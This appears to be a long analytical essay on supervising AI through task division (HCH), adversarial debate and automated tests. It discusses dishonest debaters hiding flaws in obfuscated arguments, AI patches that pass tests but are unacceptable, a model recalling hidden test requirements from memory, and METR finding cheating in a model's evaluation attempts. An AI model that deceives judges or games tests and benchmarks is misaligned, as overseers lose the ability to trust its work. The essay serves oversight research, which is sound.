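Dividing a question into simple pieces can still produce a wrong answer if the division leaves something out. In the tram example, suppose 35,000 of South's 50,000 daily trips would come from people who already take the bus, compared with 5,000 of North's 40,000. North then adds 35,000 new trips a day and South adds 15,000, and North is also cheaper. The city has chosen the wrong line, although all six workers below the top answered correctly. Asking 300 workers each question would produce the same figures. The list of subquestions that Christiano and colleagues drew up includes current transit use, so a careful person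 can think of it, but someone has to do so. Workers could also vote on how to divide the question, which helps if most of them would have remembered the bus.

### Why a tree of copies might not fail as a bureaucracy does

Wentworth called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and its defenders reply that it lacks much of what makes real bureaucracies fail. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies have no careers to protect and no politics, because each has learned only to solve the problem in front of it. The copies also don't have to work efficiently. If ten copies do 10% better than one, that is enough to train the next model, whereas a company that hired ten people for a 10% improvement would soon go out of business. The copies can also work one after another, so they can share tasks that people cannot do in parallel. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thinks it matters that the copies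 are identical, and he expects a coalition of copies of himself to do far better than he does alone.

Having so many workers changes how a sensible manager would use them. One of Wentworth's critics, the reader who wanted to give the whole question to many teams, suggested that HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. In a tree of 10,101 people, 1% is still about 101 people. The critic thought the result would look more like science than an office, with more failures than successes.

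Wentworth accepts some of this. He thinks a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he does, and a larger group would do fine mainly because it would not use very many of its members. But he objects to relying on the checks. HCH spends 99% of its effort on checking only if the person at the top decides it should, and that person then has to work out which checks would catch the mistakes that matter. Wentworth noticed that whenever somebody raised a problem with HCH, the answer was that the humans could just do something to avoid it. He inferred that the plan depends on a long, unwritten list of things the humans must remember to do. If the top person asks the tree for the list, the copies will have to ask their own copies, and Wentworth wanted to know where that ends and why the list would be complete by then.

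His critic agreed that there was an unwritten list and said this was why the system needed a human, since people who could write everything down would not need one. The critic was imagining a hand-picked team with good tools and plenty of data, and was "pretty confident" that the team would find the right precautions within a couple of weeks.

Wentworth is right that this confidence comes from trusting the team, not from the tree. As he says, his argument also applies to a person thinking alone, who cannot see their own omissions either. He objects to schemes that reason differently from that person. Letting someone think for a very long time is at least no worse than what they would have done anyway, but a tree of 15-minute workers could be worse. The shared aims that protect the tree from office politics don't help here, because if the person at the top forgets the bus, the copies may well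 forget it too.

### Thinking that nobody can divide

Some thinking does not seem to break down into parts. *Intuition*, an essay on factored cognition, quotes Shah on how the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan solved a very hard problem. Ramanujan asked himself what form the answer should take, saw that it should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), asked himself which one, and had the answer. Shah said this did not sound very decomposable, and he considered such flashes of insight the hard cases for the hypothesis.

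The essay then argues that everyone thinks this way. People have no access to the calculation that moves their hand to catch a ball, or to the process by which they recall that eight fives are forty. They call a thought intuition when they cannot explain the result afterwards, but when they can explain it, they forget that they could not observe the thought itself. The essay calls these indivisible steps "cognitive primitives". Ramanujan had some that other mathematicians did not, and a chess master has thousands more than a beginner.

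A tree can divide a problem down to its workers' primitives but no further, because a worker always has to do the last step in their head. The tree also has trouble acquiring new primitives, since people usually build them by working through many examples, which takes more than 15 minutes. If the copied person is already an expert, the tree starts with good primitives, but according to the essay, it probably can't add many more.

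Wei Dai gave the example of translation, which a fluent speaker can do without being able to say how. Christiano proposed dividing the task anyway, so that no worker would see the whole sentence, and accepting a worse translation. After enough rounds of division, the workers might know no French at all and have to use a dictionary. He hoped that a small core of reasoning would survive, and that enough workers using it together could learn whatever they needed from the world, including French. He did not claim to know that such a core exists.

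Another difficulty is that people often discover what to ask by answering an earlier question and finding that it was the wrong one. Someone who thinks about a problem for a year can revise the question thousands of times, but a worker with 15 minutes can do so only a few times. Asking other workers in the tree what to ask next helps only if a worker can answer that without having struggled with the problem first.

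Christiano was asked how hard a problem HCH could solve if each person had a day and could ask ten questions, with ten levels in all. He said roughly as hard as going from no calculus to general relativity, provided that messages could contain pointers, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about three million years of work, but no person in it works for more than a day. The questioner was doubtful, because a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

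### How much has to divide

The strong form of the hypothesis is that a large enough tree can answer any question of interest that people could answer by thinking for long enough. Wentworth's argument about a single indivisible piece targets this form.

Training a model requires a weaker assumption than this view does. Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy alone. In support, they point out that human organisations often outperform individuals. But coordination has to keep helping as the model improves, because the model has nothing further to learn from a team of copies that can no longer beat a single copy. The training questions also have to cover every subquestion that comes up, and even a few subquestions that nobody can divide would leave gaps in what the model learns.

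For someone who wants help with judging answers, it might be enough if most of the important questions can be split up reasonably well and experts handle the rest. This standard is much easier to meet, but accepting it means giving up the hope of replacing the experts.

By its 2018 progress report, Ought had built two prototype programs and run only informal experiments with single users. It later tested parts of the idea with groups of people, in a relay-programming experiment and experiments on judging arguments about film reviews. The latest outputs it lists for the project are a tutorial and a code library for language models, both from September 2022.

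The programme's closest descendant in 2025 was probably the Hanoi system. Meyerson and colleagues present extreme division as an alternative to building ever larger models, and they claim some of the safety benefits that the earlier researchers claimed. They argue that a model that sees only one small step is easier to confine and audit, and that separate copies would find it harder to collude. Their experiment didn't test these safety claims, and a worker who sees only one step is badly placed to notice that the whole task is going wrong. They supplied the strategy in every prompt to separate carrying out a plan from devising it. In preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, they had models propose the divisions and vote on them, and they describe the results as promising.

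Others have used task division as an engineering technique. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) lets a model split a task into parts that depend on one another's results, because earlier methods could handle only fully separate parts. This makes the technique more widely useful but departs from the mostly independent tasks that Ought had in mind. *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (2026) develops mathematics for describing how questions break down, and suggests that it could help people audit systems already in use. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided, or whether finding the division would take too much computing.

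## The view that a rival can show the judge where an answer fails

The tram planners forgot the passengers who already take the bus, but a supporter of the other line would have had a good reason to mention them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using this idea to supervise AI systems. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. One side wins only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

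In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening too early could have chosen wrongly, so the debate continues until one side has nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than going through everything that might matter about the two places. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

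Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end. The best move depends on every possible continuation, but one well-played game still gives some evidence about which move is best.

Debate asks less of people than HCH does, because the AI systems work out how to divide the question and the judge follows only one branch. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

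### Three turns to one fact

Suppose Alice tells the city that tram line South would cost €300m to build, which she says is the total of the quotations for eight stretches of track. The quotation for stretch 6 is €75m, but Alice counted it as €45m, so the real total is €330m. Bob has read the quotations too.

| Turn | Alice's figures | The figure Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stretches 1–4 cost €150m, stretches 5–8 cost €150m | Stretches 5–8 |
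| 2 | Stretches 5–6 cost €70m, stretches 7–8 cost €80m | Stretches 5–6 |
| 3 | Stretch 5 costs €25m, stretch 6 costs €45m | Stretch 6 |

The judge opens the quotation for stretch 6, reads €75m and decides for Bob. Alice cannot avoid this by changing her figures along the way, because each pair has to add up to the figure she has just defended. If that figure is wrong, at least one of the pair is wrong too. If all her figures had been right, Bob would have had to dispute a true one every time, and the last quotation would have matched her figure.

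The judge has checked three sums and read one quotation. The judge never sees the other seven quotations, and accepts them because Bob wanted to win and did not dispute them. Doubling the number of facts adds only one turn, so 1,024 facts take ten turns and about a million take twenty.

### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with such a program and imagine debaters with unlimited computing power.

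When one expert presents a proof and nobody replies, this judge can decide the problems in NP, where a "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. When a rival may reply, the judge can find out whether the first expert has a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns, Alice needs a first statement such that, whatever Bob says, she has a second statement, and so on. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the problem and both sides play perfectly, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew how to rewrite any such problem as a chain of moves and replies. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

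One problem in PSPACE is to count the prime numbers with up to 100 digits. A computer could test each number in turn and keep a running total, which would take little memory but far too long. In a debate, Alice states the total for the whole range and for each half, Bob says which half's total is wrong, and they repeat this on that half. After about 330 turns they reach a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. But the debaters have to know the totals, and no real system could calculate them. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They wanted to show that a weak judge need not limit the method.

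The cryptographer Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge can also decide everything in PSPACE without a rival, by putting random questions to a single expert. But such methods need an exact mathematical definition of a right answer, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Human judgement is a black box, which people can put questions to but cannot read like a program. The result for debate still holds for calculations that consult a black box, but Shamir's does not.

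Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob gives the number of one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits, or 23 yes-or-no answers. For anything that an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This theorem also assumes all-powerful debaters.

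### What the method takes for granted

The judge must be able to settle the last step without further context. A quotation for €75m needs no explanation, but if the dispute had come down to whether the soil at stretch 6 can carry a tram, the judge might have read the engineer's report and still not known who was right. What the debaters show must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if it stays hidden.

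Bob must also be able to find the flaw. In the tram example he could, because he had read the quotations. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, which ensures he can find it, but no real system has that.

### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, with human judges. The researchers had already found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. When debaters were evasive, the researchers made both sides set out explicit claims. When debaters used ambiguous words and later chose the most convenient meaning, the researchers let the other side question a copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was in dispute. When debaters made true statements that together suggested something false, the researchers let the other side dispute whether the statements supported the answer, so a rival could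 bring up the bus passengers.

They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both sides know contain a flaw neither can locate. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing them. To argue that it has none, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which, turn after turn, could factor the number. The honest debater therefore has to guess which one to challenge, and after many turns the judge will almost certainly be looking at a true claim.

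The judge can't accept "there is a mistake somewhere" as an objection, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct proof. Whether or not the proof has a mistake, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side vouches for, while the other side says there is an error but can't locate it. Nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be right.

Suppose an argument depends on all 1,024 of its steps, and exactly one is wrong. If Bob knows where the error is, he can lead the judge to it in ten turns. If he has no idea, each debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, and he and the judge would have to check 922 different steps to have a 90% chance of finding it.

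Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to cause trouble, since the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that the proof behind the quick test is much easier to check. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater assumes the claim, argues that it supports their answer, and then repeats this with another claim. Soon several of the claims in the argument are false, but the debater doesn't know which ones. Honest arguments about the same questions also took dozens of steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

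The researchers traced the problem to how experts know things. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experience has given the expert concepts that the layperson lacks; a chess master, for example, has thousands of them. An honest debater may therefore have to defend a true answer with an argument that has little to do with why they believe it, and may be no better than anyone else at finding mistakes in that argument.

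Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw if there were one, or if it would take many flaws to make the argument wrong. They believed that no such argument supports many important decisions. If they are right, debate can settle much less than the PSPACE result had seemed to show.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate so that an honest debater never has to search for an error that is too hard to find. One debater, Alice, must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long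 the argument is. A company training a model to draft contracts, for example, could show its human raters a few sentences from each contract and still get feedback on the whole.

Their theorem also covers questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she thinks its method is flawed. She must estimate what share of people would agree with her, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in opinion, so an answer that is ten times as sensitive needs about a hundred times as many.

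The drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have a short way to reach an answer, while a version that humans could check would be far too long to write out. For a large change to a computer program, Alice would have to document every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The original form of debate was attractive because it avoided that work.

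### Estimates instead of a found flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to following one path through a large argument, but no longer required Bob to find the error. Their procedure works like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into a few subclaims.
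3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
4. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
5. They divide that subclaim in the same way and continue until they reach something a person can judge.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates are, provided she correctly says whether they are too high or too low. Suppose she supports a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates imply that Alice's answer is wrong, yet they give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he will probably be off by only 1 point. Alice therefore earns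 very little, and Bob wins if neither can locate an error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can defeat any Bob in this procedure if she can answer all the subclaims and her division is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who wins on average with effort comparable to hers. However, the divisions have to be small, because each extra subclaim multiplies the proven limit on Bob's effort by about eight.

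Stability is necessary because Bob could otherwise defeat a true argument by doubting many subclaims slightly too much. A division is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. About 50 of those 200, or one in four, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion required all 200 to be right, one wrong study could overturn it, and ρ would be 200.

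If Alice cannot find a stable division, the procedure rejects her answer even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the procedure needs stability to be useful, not to be safe. They consider the requirement natural because people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That is sensible for medical evidence, but an engineer has to be able to show that a bridge will stand even though the failure of one part could bring it down.

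The theorem also guarantees an honest Alice only a small reward. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of division, the reward is at least 1/4,096 out of a maximum of 1, which is a weak signal for training a model.

The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are co-authors on the revised version of July 2026.

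### How much can depend on one subclaim

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler procedure, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more, and the debate continues from that subclaim.

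If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her conclusion and the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers she is counting on must be wrong. Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a wrong one at random, even if he cannot tell the good papers from the bad. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one wrong paper could be enough to overturn the result, and he might have to check all 50 to find it.

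With 99 subclaims at each of five levels, a full check would cover about 9.5 billion final claims. If ρ is 4, each run of the procedure has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so 5,000 runs would catch it more than 99% of the time. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average. Each side also does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

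None of this helps when every step has to be right. Dividing an argument of 1,024 steps in half ten times gives a ρ of 2 at each level, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so random checks save nothing. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better, even when Bob is honest and helps the judge.

The judge may not need a rival if conclusions have to survive a few mistakes anyway. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. They prove that a judge can rely on a single AI system and some spot checks if the result would stay the same when a small share of the human judgements were wrong. Their method needs an exact description of the whole calculation at the start. A rival is still useful when nobody can write that description, because debaters can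 work out how to divide a question as they go.

### Whether debaters can learn to win

The theorems about debate mostly show that a winning strategy exists, but a model also has to learn one. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who find out what the judge will accept only from the verdicts. In some of the cases the paper constructs, debaters who oppose each other never learn to give the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

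They also show that wrong verdicts can do disproportionate harm. In ordinary learning from examples, the mistakes caused by a few wrong labels need not greatly outnumber those labels. In debate, a model could learn some problems with ten mistakes if the judge were perfect, but each wrong verdict can lead to about ten more. These are worst cases, and experiments are needed to find out how much judges' mistakes matter in practice.

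Lechner and colleagues also question which advantage of AI systems over people debate has to make up for. Most of the theory assumes that the advantage is greater computing power, but they think it more likely that AI systems will have learned facts about the world that people have not. They suggest that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeds because it has learned which proteins occur in nature, not because it can solve every version of an extremely hard problem. Two such systems might both correctly identify an answer as right and still be unable to break it into steps that a judge could check. Wentworth could fairly call this missing context.

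### What the judge still has to supply

In a debate, a rival looking for faults could have told the owner of the music school that a January lesson booked from Berlin appears on the teacher's rota an hour late. She could have checked this with two clocks, without knowing anything about UTC. Wentworth claims that an ignorant delegator often cannot see that work has gone wrong. But this claim is much weaker when a competent rival can reduce the fault to something the delegator can observe.

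Some last steps require more knowledge from the judge. In an example from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two AI systems argue about a large change to a program. They narrow the dispute to which version of a code library the company is using, and the judge looks it up. The judge does not have to understand the whole program, but does have to know what a library version is and see why the dispute depends on it.

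A broad question lets debaters supply context that the judge lacks, but the judge has to ask it and decide which faults matter. If the owner had asked only whether each part met her written requirements, the rival would have had nothing to dispute. Asking whether the system was good enough to pay for would have given the rival a reason to mention Berlin.

Wentworth's client who wants seven perpendicular red lines would also benefit from a debate. The honest expert could draw two perpendicular lines on a flat sheet and invite the rival to add a third perpendicular to both. The client would see that the drawing is impossible, but would still have to work out what to ask for instead.

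## The view that tests and outcomes can replace understanding

A debate judge has to follow at least a short piece of argument, but a delegator who can try out the finished work may not need an argument at all. Programmers use test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare each output with the right one. Mathematicians can give a proof to a computer program that checks every step. A company can pay its sales staff a share of what they sell without asking how they sold it.

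People who hold this view can accept much of what Wentworth says about ignorant clients and reply that even Louis XV could have had someone count how many of each healer's patients caught smallpox.

### Tests as a way to train workers

Wei argues that anyone who can score answers to a task automatically can also train a model on it, because a model can learn by trying many answers and receiving a score for each. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

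He calls a task verifiable if everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the score closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the scores can rank one solution above another. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly check whether the eleven fit without overlapping, and a smaller outer hexagon is a better solution. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks at very large scale, works on problems of this kind. Nobody has to know how it found an arrangement, or whether it could do the same with twelve hexagons, to judge the result.

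Karpathy, another AI researcher, also thinks that verifiability best predicts which tasks AI will learn, because a model can practise verifiable tasks. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that the model must be able to restart after a failed attempt and make a great many attempts.

Wei's evidence is that AI systems have solved most proposed benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. But he also says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few scores for tasks that are hard to verify, so they cannot easily show that progress on those tasks has been slower.

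Even if the law is true, a model trained this way gets better at whatever the check measures. Someone still has to make sure the check measures what the delegator wants, and Wei assumes in the first and fourth properties that someone already has.

### Dividing a task until each part has a test

Tomašev and colleagues turn the idea into a rule for dividing work, which they call contract-first decomposition. A delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If a part is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing it until someone can check every piece, for example with automated tests or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents that provide services, concludes that people should plan how to demonstrate completion before the work starts.

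The rule works well for long multiplication but badly for what Tomašev and colleagues call highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo. A delegator could divide the logo into testable requirements, such as a file that opens, a design in two colours, and a name that is readable at thumbnail size, but an ugly logo could meet them all. Tomašev and colleagues say that such tasks typically need a person to specify what is valuable and comment on successive versions, so the delegator stays involved.

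Dividing a task further also creates more interfaces, and each one needs its own test. Tests of the separate parts would have missed the fault in Lisbon.

The proposal offers other checks for outcomes the delegator cannot inspect directly. An outside auditor can inspect them, but this brings back the problem of choosing an auditor. Cryptography can prove that a worker ran a particular program correctly on particular data without revealing the data, but it cannot prove that this was the right program to run. Several AI agents can also judge the result, with a reward for those who side with the majority, but this would reward agreement whether or not the majority is right.

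### Someone has to write the test

Wentworth illustrates the main objection with an example. He is building an app and pays a contractor to write part of it, and the contractor sends back a large chunk of C code. Wentworth wants to know whether the code does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools, which prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, are supposed to answer both questions. But he would first have to express what he wants in the tool's language. He expects this to take at least as much work as writing the code, and often he does not understand what he wants well enough to do it. He also expects a good security specialist to distrust the tool's assumptions.

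He is right about apps, but a specification can be much shorter than the program. Writing a program that sorts a list quickly takes some ingenuity, but its complete specification has only two clauses: the output is in order, and it contains exactly the same items as the input. It is easy to forget the second clause, and then a program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is in order.

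Tests also cover only the inputs somebody chose. Suppose the Lisbon owner tests her repaired booking system with a pupil in New York, once in January and once in July. A program that assumes New York is always five hours behind Lisbon passes both times. But the United States puts its clocks forward two or three weeks before Europe does, so the difference is four hours for part of every March. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. This matters a great deal for security, because an attacker will look for the inputs that nobody tried.

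Keles, whose writing Wei recommends, similarly asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. He thinks the facts a machine checks depend on who chose them.

One reader replied to Wentworth that a good reviewer who cannot follow a piece of code rejects it or asks for a simpler version. The reader thought the dangerous cases, where the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something, were rare and that a system could be designed to tolerate them. Competent software teams work this way, but the reply assumes a good reviewer, which the client in Wentworth's example may not have.

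Another reader thought the argument had confused two meanings of "problem". Wentworth had said that choosing the best refrigerator for his long-term values lies outside NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The reader pointed out that complexity theory covers only exactly stated questions, and that nobody can state this one exactly, so a faster computer would not help. This correction places the difficulty in stating the question rather than in checking the answer, which supports Wentworth's main point.

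In a related exchange, a critic said he could tell whether a water bottle was watertight or a pepper grinder ground pepper, although he could make neither. Wentworth agreed that people can easily buy whatever they can easily check, but said the easy checks usually leave out something important. A desk chair can feel comfortable in the shop and then give its buyer a sore neck after weeks of work at an awkward angle. The critic still thought the central property of a chair was easy to verify. Both are right about chairs, but they disagree about how much the unchecked properties matter. They hardly matter for a water bottle, but a single security hole in code that handles payments can cost more than the program was worth.

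### Patches that pass and patches that people would accept

Software offers the best evidence on how reliably passing a test shows that work is good, because the same work can be tested automatically and reviewed by an expert. *Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compares the two methods on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half, and the function's original author had written 26 tests for it.

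An AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests and passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers then read 15 of its patches, or proposed changes to the program, and found none that a project could have accepted without further changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong in a way the tests did not detect. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed.

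That study was small, the model it tested is now old, and the reviewers did not run the projects themselves. A follow-up by METR (2026) addressed some of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems.

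The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR expressed every result as a share of that figure. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, the model would score 50%. After this correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

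Some rejections concerned style or the project's own conventions, while others concerned patches that broke other code or did not fix the fault. A client who never reads the code may not care about style, but whoever has to change the program next year will. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and, unlike a human developer, no chance to respond to comments, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The 68% figure also suggests that expert review is an imperfect alternative to tests, since experts turned down about a third of the work that their own projects had already accepted.

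### Tests that reject good work

The maintainers caught bad patches that the tests had passed. Tests can also fail good patches, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often this happened on the same benchmark. The benchmark's creators had tried to prevent this by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems before selecting 500.

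OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had repaired three.

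The audit covered only problems that a model had trouble with, so it is weak evidence of how often the tests accept bad work. It did find another reason to distrust a pass, which is that the model may be relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the release notes for a later version of the software.

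OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers counted 249. The engineers found that tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and their supervisor found this in only 4.1%.

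If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these tasks had tests that were too lenient. On others, the model may have guessed or memorized an unstated requirement.

Tests can still be useful despite the faults that engineers found in these audits. Engineers can repair the faults, and OpenAI notes that AI systems now make the search for them easier. But it took five or six experienced engineers per problem to check whether the tests were sound, and a delegator who turned to tests for lack of expertise would have to hire such engineers.

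### One set of results and three scores

Even with a sound test, someone must decide what counts as passing. METR measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the evaluators classed a number of the model's attempts as cheating.

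| How the evaluators count the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (their usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where they trust their tasks |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model did the same work in all three cases. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting the cheating as failure is surely right for most purposes, but that judgment can't be left to a scoring program alone. Someone had to look at how the model got its result, which a delegator who relies on tests hopes to avoid.

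### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has the most reliable test. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check the proof. A small core program checks whether every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. If every step does, the theorem holds, whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof. A reader can skip thousands of lines of proof and read only the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, which Lean will list.

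Lean does not check that a formal theorem means what its author intended. Its natural numbers cannot be negative, so 2 − 5 is 0 unless the author chooses a type of number that can be. The rule that a − b + b equals a is therefore false for natural numbers, since 2 − 5 + 5 is 5. An author who forgets this may write a different conjecture from the one intended, and it could be much easier to prove.

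Something similar happened with Erdős problem 124, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed about writing large whole numbers as sums of a restricted kind. He stated it in several papers but left out a condition in some of them. In late 2025, a theorem-proving program called Aristotle produced a Lean proof of the version without the condition, and that version follows easily from a known result. The proof was correct but did not settle the harder version in his other papers. People who knew the problem's history noticed the difference, which Lean could not have detected.

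The question became pressing on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and grouped the results into 372 families. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of these 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% come with a complete Lean proof. The paper reports that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

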